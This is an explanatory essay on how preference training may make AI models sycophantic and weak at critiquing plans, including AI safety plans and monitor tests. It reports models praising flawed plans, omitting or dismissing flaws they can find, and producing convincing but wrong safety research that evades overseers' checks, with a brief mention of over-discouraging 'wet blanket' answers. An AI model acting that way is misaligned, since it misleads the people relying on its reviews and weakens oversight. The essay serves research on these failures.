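# Agreeableness from assistant training as an obstacle to adversarial critique

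## What adversarial critique is and how assistant training could weaken it

Adversarial critique is the deliberate search for ways a plan, proof or design could fail, including failures caused by an opponent. People now ask language models to do this when reviewing code, refereeing papers and looking for holes in plans for keeping AI systems safe. The last of these matters most if AI is to take over parts of safety research. But these models are assistants that developers have trained to be helpful to the user, partly by rewarding answers that people like, and people often like agreement. Such training could leave a model inclined to endorse a plan that it should attack.

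Suppose a researcher wants to let an AI agent work unsupervised as long as a monitor, a second model that reads everything the agent does, raises no alarm. To show that the monitor is reliable, she has the agent commit a hundred acts of sabotage and counts how many the monitor catches. But she never tells the agent to hide the sabotage, so her test only measures how well the monitor catches unconcealed sabotage, when the main reason to have a monitor is to catch an agent that hides what it does. She asks an assistant to review the plan. The assistant calls it thoughtful and well structured, then suggests a larger sample, error bars and a clearer account of logging. These suggestions are sensible, but none of them addresses the flaw, and she runs the test with more confidence than she had before.

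The case is invented, but *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) calls this type of flaw a blocked mechanism, meaning that the set-up removes the situation in which the thing under test would be useful. *Tampered ML* is a benchmark that pairs real experiment designs with copies containing one planted flaw.

### Approving a plan and attacking it

The habit of mind that the review called for is known in computer security as the security mindset. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) explains that good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how to make them fail. Schneier's own example is a toy ant farm that came with a card to post to the manufacturer, which then mailed the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants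 to anyone he named. In another example, a student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and asked whether anyone who knew the name could have taken the car.

Several readers of the essay objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied to one of them that engineers mostly examine unintelligent failures, such as a flood under the foundations or lightning on a power line, while security people examine failures that an intelligent opponent deliberately causes. His distinction fits the researcher's plan fairly well, since a larger sample and error bars protect the monitor test against bad luck, but only the question about hiding protects it against an adversary.

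Even the habit of imagining adversaries may not be enough. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, calls this habit "ordinary paranoia", the easier half of the security mindset. People who have only that half overestimate their own safety.

Approving a plan and attacking it are also logically different tasks. A reviewer who approves a plan is asserting that it has no serious failure in any of the ways it could go, while one who attacks it only needs to find one failure. A reviewer who checks that the plan works in the expected case can stop there and feel finished, but one who attacks it and finds nothing has learned only that this search found nothing. Emmett Shear, a programmer who was in charge of both building and security at his own company, commented under Schneier's essay that he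 could not do both on the same day.

Models show a similar effect. Using 896 hard pairs of designs from their benchmark, Ebadian and colleagues asked models either to say which design was sounder or to find the flawed one, given that one contained a flaw. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better when told to look for a flaw. That request also reveals that a flaw exists, so the gain does not come purely from the change of task. But accuracy also rose when the researchers supplied separate methodological reviews of the two designs and gave no hint of tampering.

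### How developers make an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains a model to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model. The training text includes both hostile reviews and fan mail, and a base model will continue either.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions, including their format and manner. If the example reviews open with praise and close with small suggestions, the model's reviews will tend to do the same.

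Preference training then moves the model towards the answers that people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people rank or compare them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and then trains the assistant to score well with it, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For a prompt x and an answer y, training pushes up the average value of

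r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the earlier probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes less compute and trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

No term in that expression measures whether the answer found the flaw in the plan. The score can reflect this only to the extent that the people rating answers, or the model used in their place, noticed the flaw and rewarded an answer for naming it. The researcher in the example did not notice the flaw and would probably have given a good mark to the pleasant review she received.

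Verifiable-reward training replaces opinion with an automatic check, such as a test suite for code or the known answer to a mathematics problem. Safety plans don't come with such a check. Unless somebody builds one, for instance by planting flaws in a plan for the model to find, this stage gives the model little direct practice in reviewing plans.

The order and number of these stages vary. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the chat version of Olmo 3 as going through SFT, then DPO, then verifiable-reward training. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe has eight stages and ends with RLHF, which is used to shape open-ended answers where no firm check exists. A review of a plan is that kind of answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work with verifiable rewards. Two assistants can therefore both have had "assistant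 training" but quite different exposure to human approval.

Outsiders can rarely tell which stage of training made a model more agreeable. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained and then underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant in line with the company's constitution, a document of intended values. *Olmo 3* (2025) is more useful to researchers because the release includes the data and intermediate models for every stage. This allowed *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) to find that unwarranted agreement in the 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled after direct preference optimization (DPO).

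### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts do not warrant it. Agreement that the facts support is not sycophancy, however warm its tone. Researchers mostly accept this core definition but disagree about borderline cases.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions in 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. Most of the papers (44) cover explicit agreement with a checkable error, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Eleven cover a model that continues without correcting a flawed premise, as happened to the researcher. Five cover implicit attention to the user's emotions, including avoiding feedback that might cause discomfort.

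Benchmarks rank models differently depending on which kind of sycophancy they test. SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which tests validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranks it as the least.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts agreed far less about which behaviours qualify. Each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean that any expert could stand in for any other. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and implicit deference to a position averaged 1.20, but implicit deference to the person, which includes holding back feedback that might hurt, averaged 0.14, close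 to neutral. The researcher's review looks sycophantic when described as leaving a false assumption in place, but to many experts it looks like ordinary tact when described as sparing her feelings.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead places the start of sycophancy at the point where accommodating the user compromises the answer's epistemic integrity. It also grades cases by how much harm could follow, which suits safety plans because most omissions are trivial but a few are fatal.

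Others object to the word "sycophancy". Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, that language models have no such motives, and that "complacent" better describes a system that lets claims pass unchallenged. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, complain that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. They suggest a term such as "agreeableness bias" for work that doesn't measure this. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) partly answers their complaint with a validated measure of perceived sycophancy.

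The user's perception is a poor way to judge critique, though. Someone who cannot see the flaw in her own plan will not notice that the review left it out, and may well find the review balanced. To test critique, evaluators need work whose flaws somebody already knows.

Identifying sycophancy also requires some check on what the model knows, because a model can agree with a false claim out of ignorance rather than deference. Under the strict definition in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a model is sycophantic only when it endorses something it knows to be untrue. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) likewise counts only cases in which the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt.

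### Three failures behind the same review

The researcher's review could have gone wrong in three ways, and a repair for one may do nothing for the others.

A model may fail to criticize a flawed premise because it does not notice the flaw. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on recommendation requests that rested on flawed premises. On average, the models detected about half of the flaws (0.515). Once a model had detected a flaw, it could usually locate it and choose a suitable response, so the bottleneck in this benchmark was detection. Making a model less agreeable will not help it criticize flaws it cannot detect.

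A model may fail to report a flaw that it is able to find. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) compared how often 15 models criticised flawed premises with and without an instruction to check for errors. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 identified 73.2% and o4-mini 74.2%; without it, rates were generally low. Both are old models by now. The gap shows that they could find many of the flaws, but not that they noticed them in the uninstructed run and left them out, since they may never have looked. It is also a reason for caution about *RPCBench*, because a low rate of unprompted detection combines flaws that a model cannot see with flaws that it would have found on request.

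A review may also name a flaw, judge it outweighed, and approve the plan anyway. Ebadian and colleagues often found this when they read the reasoning behind wrong choices. Models named the planted flaw, then dismissed it as standard practice or accepted the proposal's own justification for it. In one case, a model wrote that leaving failures out of a win rate "raises a red flag", but when the same two designs appeared in the opposite order, it described the exclusion as a perfect solution. No user in these tests had a favourite design, so sycophancy cannot explain the errors. Poor weighing of evidence can lead to the same approval as sycophancy, so researchers have to rule it out before they attribute the approval to agreeableness.

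### Discrimination and the flagging threshold

Critics can differ in discrimination, which is how well they tell flawed work from sound work, and in flagging threshold, which is how much suspicion they need before they report a flaw. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, has a separate measure for each.

Imagine that a critic gives each plan a suspicion score. Sound plans average 0 and flawed plans average somewhat more, and both groups scatter around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, written d′, is the critic's discrimination. The critic reports a flaw whenever the score passes its threshold. Let H be the share of flawed plans that it flags and F the share of sound plans that it flags, which are its false alarms. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

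d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. c is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the two groups, so a positive c means the critic is biased against reporting flaws.

Three hypothetical critics have the same discrimination, d′ = 1.5, but different thresholds. The neutral critic's threshold is at the midpoint, 0.75. The reluctant critic's is one standard deviation higher, and the harsh critic's is one standard deviation lower.

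| Critic | Threshold | Flaws caught | False alarms | Correct verdicts if half the plans are flawed | Correct verdicts if one in ten is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 1.75 | 40% | 4% | 68% | 90% |
| Neutral | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| Harsh | −0.25 | 96% | 60% | 68% | 46% |

A developer who turned the reluctant critic into the harsh one could report that it now catches 96% of flaws instead of 40%. But it would also reject six in ten sound plans, and it would be no better at telling good plans from bad because only its threshold would have changed. Catching 77% of flaws with 4% false alarms would be real progress, but would require d′ to rise from 1.5 to 2.5.

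Accuracy obscures these differences. With an even mix of plans, the reluctant and harsh critics tie at 68%. When only one plan in ten is flawed, the reluctant critic scores highest, at 90%, even though it misses six in ten flaws and approving every plan would score the same. Dong and colleagues point to a real example from tests of when a model should call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time.

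Moving the threshold can still be the right decision. If a missed flaw could be disastrous and a false alarm costs an afternoon, a harsh critic is worth having. But the price has to be visible, and it often is not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how detailed an account of prior checking came with each one. The auditors caught at least 99% of the errors, on average, at every level of detail. In the most susceptible model, meanwhile, rejections of correct recommendations climbed from 58% to 96%. Anyone who counted only the errors caught would have seen an excellent auditor. (The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always in view, so the experiment shows little about flaws that take real searching.)

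Counting successes and misses is harder still when a reviewer names a flaw but judges it outweighed and approves the plan. That review is a success if the study scores the comments and a miss if it scores the verdict.

At least one developer checks for errors in both directions. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6 and that "wet blanket" answers, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had slightly increased. A model that had only become more willing to object would show both changes. Because the improvement was larger than the increase, the model may also have become better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. But a discouraging tone is not the same as a false alarm, and estimating d′ would require testing the model on plans whose flaws the testers already knew.

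## Theoretical arguments that rewarding approval produces weak critics

Preference training can turn a slight bias toward agreement into a strong habit of agreeing. It maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty is weak, small differences in score produce large differences in behaviour.

### How training enlarges a small preference

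Take a flawed plan and a model that can only approve it or criticise it. Let p₀ be the probability of approval before preference training and p the probability afterwards. Training then maximises

p·r(approve) + (1 − p)·r(criticise) − β·[p·log(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The maximum is where the derivative with respect to p is zero. Writing g for the score gap, r(approve) − r(criticise), this gives

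p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(g/β)

The same rule applies to more than two possible answers. The optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then scales the results so they add up to 1.

The gap g depends on the raters' preferences. Developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the share of comparisons in which raters prefer approval is 1/(1 + exp(−g)). If raters prefer approval 55 to 45, g is log(55/45), or about 0.20. Suppose the model starts by approving the flawed plan 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of approval by about 7.4, and approval rises to about 83%. With β at 1, it multiplies them by only about 1.2, and approval rises to about 45%. If raters instead prefer criticism 55 to 45, training with β at 0.1 lowers approval to about 8%.

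A model that copied its raters would approve 55% of the time. The trained model approves more often because it is maximising a score, and without the penalty it would score highest by giving the slightly preferred answer every time.

The same calculation for sound plans shows what kind of critic results. Suppose the model initially approves 80% of them, and β is 0.1.

| Raters' preference | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans approved |
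|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40% | 80% |
| Approval, 55 to 45, whatever the plan | 83% | 97% |
| Criticism, 55 to 45, whatever the plan | 8% | 35% |
| The correct verdict, 55 to 45 | 8% | 97% |

Raters who lean the same way on every plan shift the model's threshold for flagging plans, but don't change how well it tells sound plans from flawed ones. Before training, the odds of approving a sound plan are six times the odds of approving a flawed one, and that ratio stays the same whether the raters favor approval or criticism. Hiring raters who enjoy harsh reviews therefore wouldn't produce a good critic, because the resulting model would reject about two in three sound plans. But raters who pick the correct verdict just 55% of the time would produce an excellent critic, because training amplifies slight competence as readily as slight bias.

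That last result is too optimistic because the formula lets training choose the best behaviour for each plan separately, as if the model could always tell which plans were flawed. A real model that cannot see a flaw has to treat the flawed plan like a sound one. The formula also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Finally, the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the β in a published recipe is not enough on its own to calculate the rise in approval.

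Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when agreement and exp(r/β) have a positive covariance across the starting model's answers. (Here β is the penalty. The paper uses β for its inverse, so a larger β there means more pressure.) When pressure is weak, the condition is that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

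Under strong optimization pressure, a developer who checks only average scores can wrongly expect approval to fall. Suppose one approving review in twenty is so well written that it scores 1, the other approving reviews score 0, and every critical review scores 0.2. Critical reviews have the higher average, and at a β of 1 approval falls from 40% to 37%. At a β of 0.1, where the pressure is stronger, approval rises to 99% because training gives so much weight to the few approving reviews that score 1.

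Whether raters favour agreement overall depends on the average log-odds across pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, not just on how many of those comparisons agreement wins. If raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction. One decisive correction can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for pleasant answers, provided the raters can see that it is decisive.

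To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the three researchers took factual questions to which a user had attached a mistaken belief. For each question, they sampled 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. Corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but these questions had known answers, which makes a correction much easier to recognise than when reviewing a research plan.

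The same paper conjectures that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person probably shares the mistake. The conjecture is untested, but the researcher with the monitor test would be this kind of rater.

The paper also derives a repair, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the two-answer example, the right penalty is 0.20, equal to the raters' bias. But to apply it, a developer has to know which beliefs are false, and for plans that means already knowing which plans are flawed. Penalising all approval instead would only move the threshold again.

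*Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats the model as a rational learner whose picture of human preferences is too simple. It shows that if the feedback favours agreement, such a learner can settle on agreeing as its best policy.

### Research that nobody can check

Economists had a version of this argument long before language models. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model with the example of a boss who wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can work to estimate it, and the boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's estimate, so an employee who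 can guess that estimate has an incentive to move his answer towards it. Prendergast found that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest.

Some AI safety research puts the researchers themselves in the boss's position. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) imagines a developer that asks an AI how to make a far more capable successor safe. The AI's proposal looks fine at first glance but does not work, and the team adopts it because testing it would require building the dangerous system. In one variant, the AI is sycophantic and mostly supplies clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will succeed. In another, someone asks the AI to attack its own proposal and gets back arguments that sound good but have subtle, fatal gaps.

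Wentworth reasons that arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers are much easier to find than a solution, so a search will find them first. This reasoning doesn't depend on flattery and applies to any process that selects research by how convincing people find it, including preference training.

A commenter on the post replied that sycophancy should be easy to measure and reduce. One could rewrite a request in several ways that imply different opinions, put each version to the model, and average the answers. This should reduce the effect of the user's apparent beliefs on the answer. It would not help with a model that approves most plans whoever sends them, and averaging cannot recover a flaw that none of the answers mentions. The reply therefore answers Wentworth's sycophantic variant reasonably well but does not address the argument about search order.

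Even a careful team could be misled by one-sided support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user with no confirmation bias who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The AI gives her only examples that fit her hypothesis, but she takes them for a fair sample. If she thinks each example is twice as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, five examples multiply her odds of being right by 32, even though she has learned nothing about the world.

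In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, which helps show how much safety research is exposed to this problem. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary empirical science is less clear-cut to evaluate, but experiments and formal methods keep correcting it. In conceptual research, people judge a claim by thinking and arguing about it, and never get to see the answer. Carlsmith puts threat models, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) in this last group, and thinks people have a weak record of judging such work. He adds that people who review a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right, but may not have such evidence about an AI.

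He is still fairly optimistic. Much alignment research is empirical, and AI systems that did it well could run large numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating the conceptual part. Sycophancy also hurts commercial work, so companies have good reason to fix it. An AI that agrees with a developer's mistaken ideas about how to build better AI will help produce a plan that fails. But a failed plan for a better product results in a worse product, which the company can see and correct, while an agreeable review of a safety case may produce no such signal until after deployment.

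In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if the AI is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, which leaves errors concentrated among those they are least likely to catch. The same amount of review therefore provides less assurance than it did for human work. Some of the remaining errors may also be unlike any a person would make. The paper gives the example of an AI that names an evaluation file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

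They also worry about errors that many pieces of research share. In their example, an AI writes ten papers, each offering evidence that its successor is not scheming, and all ten rest on the same unrecognised assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reassuring paper is three times as likely if the successor is safe as if it is scheming, and the team starts at even odds. Ten independent papers would cut the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would be reassuring whether or not the successor is scheming. The probability is then about 1 in 11, and more papers that rest on the same assumption will not lower it. Lowering it requires a critic who challenges the assumption itself instead of reviewing each paper on its own terms.

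### Other explanations for a weak review

A sceptic could say that an AI whose safety research is convincing but wrong is bad at safety research, and that agreeableness has little to do with it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested a version of this on multiple-choice questions. They asked each of seven models the same question 50 or 100 times to measure its consistency, and later suggested a different, wrong option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the suggestion in 5.5% of cases where it had always given the same answer, and in 21.9% where its answers had varied. Uncertainty clearly explains some of the switching, but not all of it. On medical diagnosis, the models switched on average in 29% of cases even when their answers had been perfectly consistent, against 40% when they had not.

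A model can be consistently wrong, so consistent answers don't show that it knows the answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore checks whether the first answer was correct. If it was wrong, the paper calls a later switch "uninformed deference" instead of sycophancy.

Ability and agreeableness also interact. The same training that raises approval of a flawed plan from 40% to 83% raises it only to 7% in a model that starts at 1%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia argue more generally that a model that is already confident can drift only a little. If they are right, preference training does the most damage on plans the model was undecided about, and a more capable model may look less agreeable even if the rewards haven't changed.

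Complacency is another possible explanation for weak criticism. Germani and Spitale use the word to include failing to look for corrections and failing to resist rewards that favour agreement. They blame the same rewards, so their account fits the amplification formula, which doesn't include motives. But a complacent reviewer never looks for the flaw, whereas a flatterer finds it and leaves it out of the review. To measure complacency, they suggest recording how often a model accepts false premises, how often it offers corrections that nobody requested, and how much its answers change when only the prompt's wording does.

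Some evidence suggests that models can adopt a user's mistake without trying to flatter the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. They also shifted towards the user's mistake by about the same amount whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. If the models were trying to please the user, they should have shifted less when only the grader would see it.

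This does not rule out preference training as a cause, since it could easily instil a habit that persists when nobody's approval is at stake. The result also may not apply to reviews, because the researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism drives over-positive feedback on a user's work. Their comparison of models does show, though, that some of what looks like independence is reluctance to change an answer for anyone. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look far more independent. But when the suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of them and Opus 5 only 27%, even though half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct.

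Another possible explanation for weak criticism is that many models share the same blind spots, which making them less agreeable would not fix. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since an event that surprises everyone pushes all their errors in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by using estimation questions with fixed answers. On three of its four data sets, pooling 14 or 15 models reduced their bias by a factor of 1.04 at most, whereas independent errors would have allowed a reduction by a factor of nearly 4. Neither paper tested models on finding flaws, but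 if their errors are similarly correlated in that task, a panel of AI reviewers may be little better than a single reviewer.

These explanations predict different things when somebody gives a model a plan with a known flaw and then changes one condition at a time.

| Explanation | The plan is a stranger's, not the user's | The request is to find the most serious flaw | Other reviewers see the plan |
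|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The model names the flaw more often | It usually names the flaw | Other models name it if the plan is not their user's |
| Complacency | Little change | It usually names the flaw | Other models name it if told to search |
| Lack of ability | Little change | It misses the flaw or objects to something else | A more capable model finds it |
| Shared blind spot | Little change | It misses the flaw | Other models miss it too, but some people find it |

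Testers should also ask the model to find a flaw in sound plans, and count the false alarms. If a model has learned to hold back criticism from everyone, its flattery can look like complacency. To distinguish the two, testers can ask the model, after a favourable review, how likely the plan is to have a serious flaw, and tell it that the plan's author will not see the reply. A high estimate would suggest that the model had doubts and left them out of the review, although the question itself may prompt the model to look for flaws it did not look for earlier.

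None of these comparisons would show that preference training was the cause. To test that, researchers need to have the same model review the same flawed and sound plans before and after that training. If the raters simply liked approval, the trained model should approve more of both, but the ratio of its odds of approving a sound plan to its odds of approving a flawed one should stay about the same. A fall in that ratio would mean that training had also made the model worse at telling sound plans from flawed ones, and a later instruction to be harsher would not restore that ability.

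## Evidence from preference data and training stages

By the amplification formula, raters who prefer approval 55 to 45 can double the rate at which a model approves flawed plans. Only data can show whether real raters have that preference and whether models become more agreeable during preference training. Two studies from late 2026 make it hard to defend a simple yes to both questions, which had been the usual answer for a couple of years, largely because of one paper.

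### The original case against human feedback

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They first asked for feedback on each text alone, then asked again with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the original feedback. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it.

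This experiment resembles the review of the monitor test, but it measures tone. A reviewer who listed the same errors in kinder words would count as sycophantic, and the score doesn't show whether the reviewer left out any errors.

To look for a cause, the team took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choice with the others held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, but raters also favoured truthful answers, and no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Even this small lean, 56 to 44, is slightly larger than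 the one in the worked example.

Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared its scores for a persuasive answer endorsing the mistake and an answer correcting it. When the correction was bare, along the lines of "that doesn't seem right to me", the endorsement scored higher 95% of the time. Much of that is probably a preference for substance, since the bare correction explained nothing. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. The endorsements were hard to beat because the researchers had selected each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. A subtle flaw in a research plan is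 more like the hard misconceptions than the easy ones.

The reward model could detect many of the flattering answers that it otherwise scored highly. It selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful ones.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user and repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, the chosen answers repeated those mistakes less often and followed users' guesses less. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, which the team took as a sign that pre-training and SFT probably contributed.

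### How strongly raters prefer agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) returned to the raters' choices but did not count all agreement as sycophancy. They separated warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim that calls for correction. A model grader labelled each user's claim with categories such as valid, invalid or contested, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges 92% of the time.

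They applied the grader to three sets of human comparisons. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons where raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share where they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Answers equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
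| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly call people's preference for agreeable answers weak, but preference training can strengthen it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is above the 55% in the worked example and close to what Sharma's team found in HH-RLHF, so the two papers disagree mainly about how to interpret the numbers.

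Their better argument is that if raters favour agreement mainly when the user is right, they are teaching the model to recognise when users are right.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
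| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment shows a small preference for agreement on valid claims and a small preference against it on invalid ones, which is the pattern a developer would want. HH-RLHF raters still leaned towards agreement on invalid moral claims, but much less. Chatbot Arena raters leaned towards agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, which would train a model to agree when it should object. This comparison mixes moral with factual claims, so some of the difference may come from the subject. The datasets also differed in how the gap changed between low-stakes and high-stakes claims. It rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

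Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, and the large gap on invalid claims there fits the conjecture. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

Rewarding agreement is reasonable when a dataset is full of valid claims, but a model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn to agree with both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it, because they audited the raters' choices and did not train a model on them.

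### Agreement from a judge's rubric and a user's profile

Developers often replace human raters with a model that scores answers against a written rubric. The Meta team tested whether a rubric for a pleasant trait could also reward agreeing with the user. They started with 3,602 values that assistants express in conversation and chose 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the scoring model favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each and did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

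They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps against each rubric, and trained another copy against a rubric for the opposite value. For all 20 values, the copy trained against the original rubric showed more inappropriate agreement, with an average of 39.88% compared with 36.93%.

Ordinary training with a neutral judge produced 37.89%, and the agreeable rubrics added only about 2 points, a small effect for a deliberate worst case. But the difference grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Asking a judge to reward kindness therefore does not necessarily make a model sycophantic, and much depends on how the rubric defines kindness.

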